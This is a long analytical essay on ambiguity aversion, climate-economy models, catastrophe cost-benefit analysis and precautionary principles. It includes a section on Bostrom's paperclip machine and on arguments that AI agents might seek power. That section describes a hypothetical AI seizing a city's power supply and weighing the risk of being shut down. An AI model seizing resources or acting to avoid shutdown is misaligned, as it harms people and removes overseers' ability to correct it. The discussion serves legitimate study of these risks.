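### Climate models with ambiguity aversion

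Other economists have added ambiguity aversion to numerical models that link the economy to the climate. These models compute the optimal carbon tax or the optimal cut in emissions.

Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger studied tipping points, temperatures beyond which the climate changes abruptly and irreversibly. In their 2014 model, which had no ambiguity aversion, possible tipping points lowered the optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In 2016 they assumed that the policymaker did not know the probability of tipping and was averse to that ambiguity. This raised the optimal carbon tax only slightly. They separated two effects of abatement. It makes tipping less likely, and it changes how well off people are before and after tipping. The second effect need not favour more abatement.

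Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni (2017) used experts' estimates of the chance of a climate catastrophe and found that ambiguity aversion justified more abatement. The effect depended mainly on how the experts' disagreement changed as abatement increased. If abatement does most good under the most pessimistic estimates, it also reduces the experts' disagreement, so an ambiguity-averse planner wants more of it.

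Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal (2013) applied the smooth ambiguity model to DICE, Nordhaus's climate model. The value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion, by a very large amount in some plausible cases. Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Peter Hansen (2020) treated the harm from a tonne of carbon like the price of an asset and adjusted it for risk, ambiguity and the possibility that every model is wrong, using penalties like those in robust control.

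In all of these models, willingness to pay is finite. When a planner chooses among a fixed list of estimates, the most pessimistic one limits how much her aversion to unknown risks can add to what she would pay. Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe at between 0.1% and 1%, with an average of 0.55%, and λ is 100. By the formula above, a planner who used the average would pay up to 35% of consumption to remove the danger, and one who used the 1% estimate would pay up to 50%. Raising λ to 1,000 would have a larger effect than switching to the 1% estimate, because the planner who used the average would then pay up to 85%.

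Assumptions about damage also keep the numbers finite. According to Weitzman, most climate-economy models divide consumption by 1 + a(ΔT)², where ΔT is the warming and a is a constant chosen to fit estimates for 2°C or 3°C. If 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 2%, this formula gives losses of 18% at 10°C and 48% at 20°C. Weitzman thought that warming on this scale would cause mass extinctions and effectively destroy the planet as we know it. He preferred an exponential formula, which gives 20% and 59% when fitted to the same 2% loss. Both formulas give losses far below the 99% that a λ of 100 implies for the death of a society.

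### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies

Governments can justify substantial protection against catastrophes without assuming fat tails or ambiguity aversion. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of at least one such event at 17% over the next century and about 1.85% over the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

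Their proposed programme includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 330 million, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the range used by the U.S. Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

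The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which rests on judgement because no catastrophe of this size has happened. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would still break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. If it reduced the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits would be over twenty times the cost, using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

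The programme would cost well under 1% of American output each year, so the interaction that Martin and Pindyck describe would be slight. Shulman and Thornley also oppose unlimited government spending. Some people think that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, which in Weitzman's terms amounts to an enormous λ. A government that acted on this view would accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future. If each American would pay $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

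They expect further spending to yield steeply diminishing returns, partly because protective measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance and early detection the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

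## Thought experiments: agents whose own wants can be fully met

Most of the agents discussed so far stopped buying protection because they had a better use for the money. The merchant dismissed his guards when their wages exceeded the losses they prevented, and a society that paid to avert one catastrophe had less left to enjoy. Philosophers have also imagined agents that have no better use for their money, because they want only a limited amount of anything and already have it.

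### The machine that keeps counting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a very capable machine whose only goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million. He thinks it might never stop working, because a sensible Bayesian agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has failed (quoted in John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). The machine knows about its paperclips only through its sensors and memory, and either could be wrong. If the goal is at least a million, it keeps making more in case some of them are not really there. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would mean failure, so it recounts them instead. Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to search for obscure ways in which it might have failed.

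In one thought experiment, a machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, which gives it a ceiling and a floor. The machine has a single prior, which may be perfectly calibrated, and no aversion to ambiguity. Risk aversion makes no difference because, with only two possible outcomes, any expected-utility agent picks the plan most likely to produce the better one. The same is true of bets on Ellsberg's urn.

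Suppose the machine starts with a 10% chance of having miscounted, and each recount costs one coin and cuts that chance by 90%. After five recounts the chance is one in a million. Another recount is always worth something to the machine, so checking passes the marginal test, as the merchant's tenth guard did. But unlike the merchant, the machine has no other use for its coins. It spends 100% of them on recounts, whether it has a hundred or a billion, so it also passes the share test.

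The size of the order is irrelevant. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the book, makes the same point with ten paperclips.

### Reasons to stop counting

Real agents usually want more than one thing. If the machine has a second goal, and each coin left over for it is worth one billionth as much as the paperclips, the eighth recount is still worth a coin because it lowers the machine's doubt by about nine billionths. The ninth would lower it by less than one billionth. The machine therefore spends eight coins on recounts whether it has a million coins or a billion.

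Doubt may fall more slowly than this, since a faulty sensor gives the same wrong answer every time and the machine has to find new ways to check. If the machine's doubt after spending *s* coins is 0.1/(1 + *s*), it stops checking at 9,999 coins. That is far more than eight but still a fixed sum, so checking fails the total test.

But the second goal must have a use for extra coins. Suppose the machine also wants one designer suit, one handbag and one watch. It can soon buy all three, but any of them might be fake, so it now has four things to check instead of one. A goal that conflicts with using up resources, such as preserving wildlife, would restrain it better.

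Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a similar objection to arguments that advanced AI systems would seek power. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that something is useful for a goal, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The first claim is like the marginal test. Bostrom's example shows that another recount is always useful to the machine, but only an agent with no competing goals would spend everything on recounts.

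A deadline can remove the reason to recount. A recount is valuable only because the machine could correct any mistake it found. If the order is for a million paperclips today, the machine can't correct a mistake it finds tomorrow, so from midnight a recount is worth nothing. A goal of acting "as soon as possible" has no such cutoff. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that hoarding resources would only delay the milk. That is true until the agent delivers it. Afterwards the agent might still doubt whether it had, and a late delivery would be better than none, so it would have a reason to go on checking. If the goal were to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, that reason would disappear once the time was up.

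Checking can also be dangerous. Consider a machine that must make ten million paperclips every year. After thousands of recounts, the chance that this year's total is wrong might be one in a trillion. Seizing a city's power supply for one more check might carry a one-in-a-million chance that people fight back and shut the machine down, and it would then miss its target in every future year. It would do better to leave the city alone. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives a related reason for restraint. If a machine depends on what people produce and is patient enough, it takes only some of their output, because taking more now would make them less productive and leave it less to take later.

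This reply is weaker for a one-off order, because once the machine has made the million paperclips, shutting it down cannot change that. It is also weaker for a machine that nobody could resist, which is the case that worried Bostrom. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible result more abstractly. He assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, so utility always has a maximum and a minimum, and asks what an agent would do if its utility function were drawn at random. He finds some truth in the claim that most such agents would want power, but their options often cannot be ranked by how much power they bring without knowing the agent's final goals. The claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that expects resistance could also spend its resources on defeating it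 rather than restrain itself.

A programmer might instead tell the machine to stop when it is 95% sure. With the numbers above, one recount would be enough. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the machine would reach 95% in a way people would find natural. The rule also allows endless checking, because a machine that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is indifferent between counting once and counting forever. Commenters on the reading group's guide suggested limiting the energy the machine may use or the area it may touch. Such a limit would end the checking, but only because someone else had decided how much was enough.

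### Why not remove the ceiling?

A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible could always use another coin to get another paperclip. It would be no safer to live with. Unlimited utility also creates a difficulty for the theory of ideal reasoning. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent that gives a positive probability to every environment a computer program could generate. He proved that if the agent's utility has no ceiling, in a sense that a program can exploit, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or infinite.

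The proof compares how fast probability falls along a list of programs, each describing an environment, with how fast utility can grow. Probability might halve with each place down the list, so that the hundredth environment gets about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But some early programs describe astronomically large amounts of utility, just as a few symbols are enough to write 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100. De Blanc showed that for infinitely many programs, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1, so the sum that gives expected utility never converges. If utility has no lower bound, programs that describe enormous losses have the same effect in the other direction.

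An agent in this position cannot rank its options, and neither can a saver whose fear passes the breakdown point. The theorem does not apply to an agent that rules out most environments in advance. De Blanc also assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, as if a man cared about seeing his family but not about his family, and he calls this assumption philosophically questionable. Still, the result gives an open-minded reasoner a good reason to have bounded utility. When its utility is near the upper bound, such an agent has the same reason for caution as the owner of ninety-nine million, who had far more to lose than to gain.

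### The abundance argument

People too may have wants that money can fully satisfy. In an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a future in which AI has made the people who decide how society is run millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. The returns to spending on their private wants diminish quickly, but the returns to doing good diminish much more slowly or not at all, because helping the thousandth stranger is worth about as much as helping the first.

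Suppose a woman gets utility −1/c from spending c coins on herself, and one millionth of a unit from each coin she gives away. The marginal value of her own spending is 1/c², which falls to a millionth at 1,000 coins. If she has 100 coins, she keeps them all. If she has 10,000, she gives away 90%, and if she has a million, she gives away 99.9%. Her wish to do good is so weak that it doesn't affect her spending until she has more than 1,000 coins.

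Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument that most resources will go to whichever wants take the most to satisfy. They doubt that those wants will be generous. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more shrines to himself. Two rivals might each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, and no amount would satisfy both. Ideological aims can be equally hard to satisfy.

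They also look at people who are already very rich. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that even far greater wealth would not raise the share of spending that goes to altruistic ends. It is weak because some billionaires leave their fortunes to charity when they die, and because we can't tell from the figure whether the other 94% goes to luxuries, new businesses or security. It does show that today's rich do not behave like the woman with a million coins.

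Safety is valuable because of what it protects, including the ability to do good later. It fits neither half of this argument, because it is not a private want that a person can have enough of, like dinner, and most people do not value it for its own sake, as they might value helping strangers. To estimate how much of a large fortune safety would absorb, we have to weigh it against the other uses of the money.

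### Safety against everything else

The model below is a made-up illustration, not one from the literature. An agent has R coins, spends s of them on safety, and has c = R − s left for everything else. It survives with probability s/(a + s), where a measures the danger: a coins of safety give an even chance of surviving. If it survives, it gets utility u(c), and if not, it gets zero. It therefore chooses s to maximise

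s/(a + s) · u(R − s)

At the best choice, a little more safety and a little more of everything else are equally valuable, which gives

s(a + s)/a = u(c)/u′(c)

The right-hand side is the value of survival in coins, because it divides the utility the agent would lose by dying by the utility of one more coin. The table shows how much of its fortune the agent spends on safety when a is 1.

| Utility from other spending | 100 coins | 10,000 coins | 1,000,000 coins |
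|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 − 1/c³ | 88% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 − 1/c | 49.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 − 1/√c | 31% | 13% | 4.3% |
| c | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The top row shows the paperclip machine after it has made its paperclips. It gains nothing from other spending, so it spends everything on safety and keeps nothing. In the bottom row, an agent that values money in proportion to its amount spends almost exactly what the merchant with a single vault did, 999 coins out of a million. Like the merchant, it passes the total test but fails the share test.

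The agents in the three middle rows all have a utility ceiling of 1, yet as they get richer, the share they spend on safety rises towards 100% for one, stays at half for another, and falls towards zero for the third. A rich agent has two shortfalls to reduce. If it spends s coins on safety, its chance of dying is about 1/s. If it spends c coins on other things and its utility function is 1 − 1/c, its utility is 1/c below the ceiling. Both shortfalls shrink at the same rate, so it splits its money equally. With 1 − 1/c³, the second shortfall shrinks much faster, so nearly all the money goes to safety. With 1 − 1/√c, it shrinks much more slowly, so nearly all the money goes to other things.

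A ceiling on utility therefore does not by itself determine whether hedging ends, which depends on how quickly the agent approaches the ceiling compared with how quickly protection removes the danger. If each extra coin spent on protection removed the same proportion of the remaining danger, so that the chance of dying after spending s coins were e⁻ˢ, the agent with utility 1 − 1/c would spend about 9 coins out of 100, 18 out of 10,000 and 28 out of a million. This agent's spending falls from half its fortune to almost none of it because the technology of protection has changed, while its preferences have stayed the same.

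### Why the value of life rises with income

The middle rows of the table correspond to γ values of 4, 2 and 1.5. As in the savings and climate examples, γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls. In this model, with slow protection, the share that goes to safety rises with wealth if γ is above 2 and falls if γ is below 2. Across the usual range of 2 to 5, the share therefore stays steady or rises.

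Robert Hall and Charles Jones made a closely related argument about health care in 2007. As people grow richer, a better car or a larger house adds less and less to any one year, but another year of life does not become less welcome, so they spend a growing share of their income on living longer. In the illustration, an agent with utility 1 − 1/c that spends 100 coins on itself would pay about 0.01 coins to reduce its risk of death by one in a million. At 10,000 coins it would pay about 100 for the same reduction, so a hundredfold rise in consumption raises the price it puts on its life about ten-thousandfold.

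*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) extended the idea to technologies that endanger life as well as those that save it. Because the value of life may rise faster than consumption, a rich society may prefer safety to further growth and choose a growth rate well below what it could achieve. In the 2013 draft of the paper, the best growth rate falls to zero in some cases. Such a society keeps its current level of consumption and uses the gains from progress to make life safer.

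Some evidence supports the prediction. According to *Life and Growth*, health spending is rising as a share of output in every OECD country that has data for the period, so the peculiarities of American health care cannot fully explain the rise. Hall and Jones projected that the best share of output for the United States to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. But older populations and expensive new treatments would also push the share up, and much health spending buys comfort, not survival. Ambiguity aversion isn't needed to explain any of this, because doctors and actuaries know most of the relevant odds fairly well.

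The same curvature determines which gambles a society would take. Suppose an agent could multiply its consumption by ten but might die in the attempt. With utility 1 − 1/c, it would accept at most a 0.9% chance of death if it had 100 coins, and at most 0.009% if it had 10,000. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, it would accept up to 33% at 100 coins and 20% at 10,000. Thompson reports a similar result from a 2024 paper by Jones on artificial intelligence, which found that explosive growth is worth the accompanying risk of extinction only if people's utility is close to logarithmic, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal.

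Thompson also mentions two findings about the cost of safety. Jones estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of output a year to avert catastrophic risks from AI, far below the 50% that the middle row of the table suggests. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argued in 2024 that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk, since a society that gets rich sooner also starts paying for safety sooner.

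### One small want without a limit

The ceiling in these examples matters only if every want has one. If the agent with utility 1 − 1/c also has an unlimited want that adds a millionth of a unit of utility for each coin, its utility becomes 1 − 1/c + c/1,000,000. This changes almost nothing at 100 coins, where the agent spends 49% on safety. The share falls to 10% at 10,000 coins and about 0.14% at a million. Once the agent has several thousand coins, how it spends the next one depends mainly on the small unlimited want.

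This helps the abundance argument, which assumed a weak wish to do good that can never be fully met. The same wish keeps the agent from spending its whole fortune on safety. A selfish taste with no limit, such as collecting galaxies, would reduce the share spent on safety just as well.

The case is stronger still if the good the agent does lasts after its death. A coin that pays for a vaccine today helps the child whether or not the donor is alive next year. Suppose the agent gets 1 − 1/c only if it survives, but gets a millionth of a unit for each coin it gives away, whether or not it survives. Above about 2,000 coins, it spends roughly 1,000 on safety and 1,000 on itself and gives away the rest. With a million coins, it gives away 99.8%. Its spending on safety stops growing, so that spending fails even the total test.

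Whether real altruists are like this depends partly on their morals. Someone who wants to end malaria can reach that goal and have nothing left to give for, and Forethought allows that the correct moral view might itself have a limit. It also depends on whether they trust others with their money. A donor who believes that nobody else would spend it well will want to stay alive and keep control until she has spent it. She is then in the previous case, where safety protects everything, so her spending on safety grows with her fortune, though as a share of her fortune it still shrinks toward zero.

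### Rivals who keep pace

All these shares assume that the danger stays the same while the agent grows richer. A disease or an earthquake does not grow with its victim's bank balance, but an enemy's army might, whether because the enemy is growing at the same speed or because a larger fortune is worth attacking. (Whether governments have armed themselves in this way is a question for the historical record.)

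In the model, a then rises with R. The share vanished fastest for the agent that values money in proportion to its amount.

| Danger a | Share spent on safety | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its fortune | 9% | 90% |
| 10% of its fortune | 23% | 70% |
| 50% of its fortune | 37% | 42% |
| 100% of its fortune | 41% | 29% |

These shares are the same at every level of wealth, so the agent is an open-ended hedger even though it has unlimited wants, a single prior and no ambiguity aversion. The row for 1% matches the merchant whose worst case was always one hundredth of his fortune. A danger of fixed size would not make this agent pay so much when it is rich.

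If the agent's utility also has a ceiling, it can end up spending nearly all its wealth on safety as it gets richer. With utility 1 − 1/c and a danger equal to half its fortune, it spends 84% on safety at 100 coins and 99.8% at a million. According to the abundance argument, that wealth should have been free for other purposes.

The rival can have the same problem. Suppose two agents have equal fortunes, each values money in proportion to its amount, and each one's spending is the danger the other faces. In the only equilibrium, each spends a third of its fortune and survives half the time. If each spent one coin, they would have the same odds and keep nearly all their money. But either could then improve its odds by spending a little more, so they would need an agreement that each could check. This is a harsher form of Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about positional goods, because the agents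 compete over survival rather than over who has more art.

### When nobody knows how large the danger is

The agent's uncertainty about how dangerous its world is enters the model as uncertainty about a. An agent that plans for the worst acts as if a had the highest value it takes seriously. Spending more on safety always helps, but it helps less when a is large, so that highest value is the worst case however much the agent spends.

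Suppose the agent again has a million coins and utility proportional to money. If it knows that a is 1, it spends 999 coins. If a might be as high as 100, it spends about 9,900, which is ten times as much but still only 1% of its fortune. With a billion coins and the same limit on a, it would spend about 316,000, or 0.03%. As with the merchant in his vault, a fixed worst case increases spending without making it open-ended.

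For an agent whose utility has a ceiling, the same ignorance raises spending on protection by a share of its fortune that stays large as the fortune grows. With utility 1 − 1/c, the agent spends half its fortune if a is 1. If a might be as high as 100, it spends 91%, and the percentage is about the same for ten thousand coins as for a million. This agent's hedging is open-ended even without ambiguity aversion, but the aversion makes it spend most of the half it would otherwise have kept. Evidence that ruled out the higher values of a would bring its spending back towards half.

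The next table returns to the agent with a million coins and no ceiling, and lets its fears grow.

| Highest danger it takes seriously | Coins spent on safety | Chance of surviving in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90,499 | 90% |
| 1 million | 414,214 | 29% |
| 1 billion | 499,875 | 0.05% |
| No limit | No amount is better than any other | 0% |

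As the limit on a rises, the share of its fortune that the agent spends on safety rises towards half but never exceeds it, because money spent on safety leaves less to enjoy in the unlikely event that the agent survives. If there is no limit, every plan has a worst case of zero, because however much the agent spends, some value of a makes its chance of surviving as small as one likes. The agent then has no more reason to spend money on safety than on anything else.

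An agent that plans for the worst can lose its reason to protect itself even without an unlimited set of priors. Its set only needs to include one hopeless prior, under which it dies whatever it does. An example is a prior under which Nordhaus's asteroid, too large for any technology to stop, hits the Earth. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions for the maxmin rule permit such a set. Bostrom's machine could lose its purpose in the same way. If it planned for the worst and took seriously the idea that a demon fakes every paperclip, it would have no reason to make paperclips or count them.

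As with the fearful saver past the breakdown point, the rule gives no answer. This differs from a demand for endless protection, but the two are easy to confuse because a slightly less fearful agent, just short of the limit, spends heavily.

When an agent's rule doesn't favor any plan, its choice depends on what else it cares about. If it breaks ties by choosing the plan that would be best if the danger were mild, it goes back to spending 999 coins. If it values gifts that outlast it, the worst case of each plan is the value of the gifts alone, so its best plan is to give away almost everything and protect nothing. An agent that weighs all its priors, as in the smooth ambiguity model, can still choose when one prior is hopeless. That prior gives every plan the same low value, so only the other priors affect the choice.

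## Philosophical argument: what precautionary principles demand

Many governments have signed treaties that contain the precautionary principle, which roughly means acting against a possible harm before scientists have proved that it is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that at least fourteen international documents contain variations on it. These range from a version that requires almost nothing to one that could require a society's whole income.

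### The weak, strong and catastrophic versions

The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, governments facing a possible harm that is serious or irreversible may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but does not settle how much to spend, so the merchant who spent nine coins on guards and refused to spend a tenth would have complied. Sunstein considers the weak version a useful truism. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain.

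The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. When an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if the science is unsettled, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The threat need not be serious, and the text does not require the measures to be cost-effective. In the strong version that Sunstein criticises, governments must regulate whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

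The third version applies only to catastrophes. Sunstein (2006) proposed in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that when one is possible, "it makes sense to take precautions against the worst-case scenarios". He gave three reasons, of which only the last involves ambiguity: people sometimes underestimate the expected losses from catastrophes, politicians put off measures whose benefits lie in the distant future, and some probabilities are unknown.

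He also proposed a principle for irreversible harm, which has a natural end. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) compares precaution to buying a financial option, where a regulator pays to keep a choice open until more is known. Suppose a dam is worth 10 coins if a government builds it now and 9 if it builds it next year. There is a 10% chance that scientists will discover during that year that the valley is worth 100 coins unflooded. Building now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 on average, and never building is also worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the government should pay up to 8.1 coins to keep the choice open for a year. After that it knows whether the valley is worth 100 coins and has no reason to keep paying.

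### Paralysis

Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance, because nearly every course of action, including doing nothing, might harm someone, and the principle rules out all of those. He finds the obvious complaint, that the principle would bankrupt anyone who followed it, inadequate because bankruptcy is also a danger and the principle would call for precautions against it too.

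His examples come from American regulation. A ban on nuclear power would probably mean burning more coal, which warms the climate. The substitutes for asbestos include known carcinogens. A stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved from five to more than a hundred lives a year, or about $2 million to $40 million per life. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close small water companies and drive their customers to private wells, where the water might contain more arsenic than before. So a regulator required to prevent every plausible harm could not tighten the limit or leave it unchanged.

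The regulator therefore ends up without any ranking of the options, like the worst-case planner who takes one hopeless prior seriously, and not with endless protection. Real officials still act, and Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losses more than missed gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, and tend to assume that nature is benign. Endless protection can result when an official applies the strong principle to only one danger, because a little more protection against that danger is always possible and the official has no reason to stop.

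Some defenders of the strong version read it as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* treats regulation as a default that the maker of a risky product can overturn by showing that the risk is acceptable, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists procedural readings like this one separately from readings that tell people what to do. A burden of proof does not paralyse anyone, because somebody can meet it. But it restrains only those who propose a new activity, so it does not settle how much a government should spend on protection against natural hazards such as earthquakes.

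Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) keeps the principle as a guide to action and adds conditions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution to take when the evidence of that harm meets the standard. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the same version does not also recommend against it, and efficient if no cheaper precaution is also consistent.

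Steel's test gives an answer in the nuclear case. Take the version "if there is a plausible way for a technology to cause a catastrophe, replace it". Replacing reactors with coal plants fails, because coal could plausibly cause a climate catastrophe. Replacing them with wind turbines passes, provided wind has no plausible way to cause a catastrophe. But the limit this sets on spending is rather distant, because consistency would require a rich society to stop only when its precautions themselves threatened a catastrophe, perhaps by ruining its economy. Efficiency favours the cheaper of two adequate precautions but doesn't determine what is adequate. If any chance of theft triggered the merchant's precautions, no number of guards would be enough.

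### Rawls, Harsanyi and the flight to Chicago

A second way to restrict the principle comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it. He argued that they would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, and would therefore judge a society by how its worst-off members fare. Maximin ignores probabilities, and maxmin expected utility matches it only when the set of priors contains every prior.

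The economist John Harsanyi (1975) replied with an example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. A New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, which she can take only if she flies there.

| Choice | If the plane crashes | If it lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

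Under maximin, she should keep the poor job in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much she wants the better job. Harsanyi argues that the rule violates continuity, because a bad enough outcome determines the choice regardless of its probability. Under expected utility, which takes the probability into account, if death is worth 0 to her, the excellent job 1 and the poor job 0.9, she should fly if the chance of a crash is below 10%. If the poor job is worth 0.9999, the chance must be below one in ten thousand. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

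Harsanyi's example depends on his explicit assumption that she has no chance of dying soon if she stays in New York. Without it, the worst outcome of both choices is death, so maximin ranks them equally. Maximin favours staying only if she ignores the dangers of staying, just as the strong precautionary principle favours regulation only if officials overlook the dangers of regulating.

Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold: people have no trustworthy probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the other options could turn out in ways they could hardly accept. The traveller has a good idea how often planes crash and cares a great deal about the better job, so she fails the first two conditions, and Rawls would not recommend maximin to her. Harsanyi replied that maximin gives reasonable advice only in cases where expected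 utility would give almost the same advice. If he is right, adopting maximin under Rawls's conditions would hardly increase anyone's demand for protection. The disagreement is about the first condition. Harsanyi thought a rational person can always assign some probabilities. Someone who thinks she sometimes cannot will have no expected utility in those cases to compare with maximin's advice.

Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, based a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions for using maximin. He added a fourth condition, that the outcomes people consider must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters. On his account, maximin applies to an environmental threat only when all four conditions hold.

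Two of Gardiner's conditions limit hedging in ways that earlier sections made precise. The probabilities must be unknown, so maximin no longer applies once evidence supplies them, and some option must guarantee an acceptable minimum. The condition that the agent care little about further gains can instead extend hedging as wealth grows. The agent in the last section with utility 1 − 1/c³ hardly cares about extra coins once it has a few hundred, so it meets this condition more easily as it gets richer. Gardiner's principle might therefore cover more of a very rich society's decisions than a poor one's, which would make precaution more demanding with wealth, but only for threats whose probabilities stayed unknown.

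*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle has a core. It argues that the practices of people who run navigational systems match intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's conditions do, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk-avoidance supports both Rawls's view and the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when she knows the odds. In one simple form of Buchak's theory, the weight on the better of two outcomes is the square of its probability. A 1% chance of disaster then counts as 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, and a 0.1% chance as almost 0.2%, so she treats small dangers as about twice as likely as they are. More evidence would not change this, because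 the extra weight doesn't come from ignorance, but doubling a small probability falls far short of creating an unlimited demand for protection.

Sunstein has become more sympathetic to worst-case reasoning, within limits. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in four circumstances. In three of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating the worst case, because it is bad and likely enough, because it is bad enough despite being unlikely, or because it has a fat enough tail. Only the fourth, in which regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, needs a separate rule. Even then, he warns, eliminating a danger may be very expensive or may give up a chance of enormous benefits. In *Averting Catastrophe* he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case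 is too terrible to contemplate. His 2024 essay *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* ends with a request for help from decision theorists, which he calls "mildly desperate."

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They advise readers to "avoid at all costs" any risk of this kind.

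Their main argument is that a gambler who keeps taking a small risk of losing everything will eventually lose everything. If the chance of ruin is p, independently each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, so the chance of ruin is 63%.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Ruined within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
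| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The arithmetic is correct, and a society cannot live forever with a constant risk of ruin, however small. Taleb and colleagues go further and conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That does not follow for a risk that a society runs only once, or for one that shrinks. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never being ruined is about 82%.

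Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so any positive probability of ruin makes the expected harm infinite. But then a 1% chance of ruin is as bad as a 50% chance. Weitzman's planner had the same difficulty when her expected utility was minus infinity. Taleb and colleagues avoid it by treating some risks as having practically zero probability. For example, they consider scratching one's nose safe because trillions of small variations have occurred in nature over three billion years without ending life.

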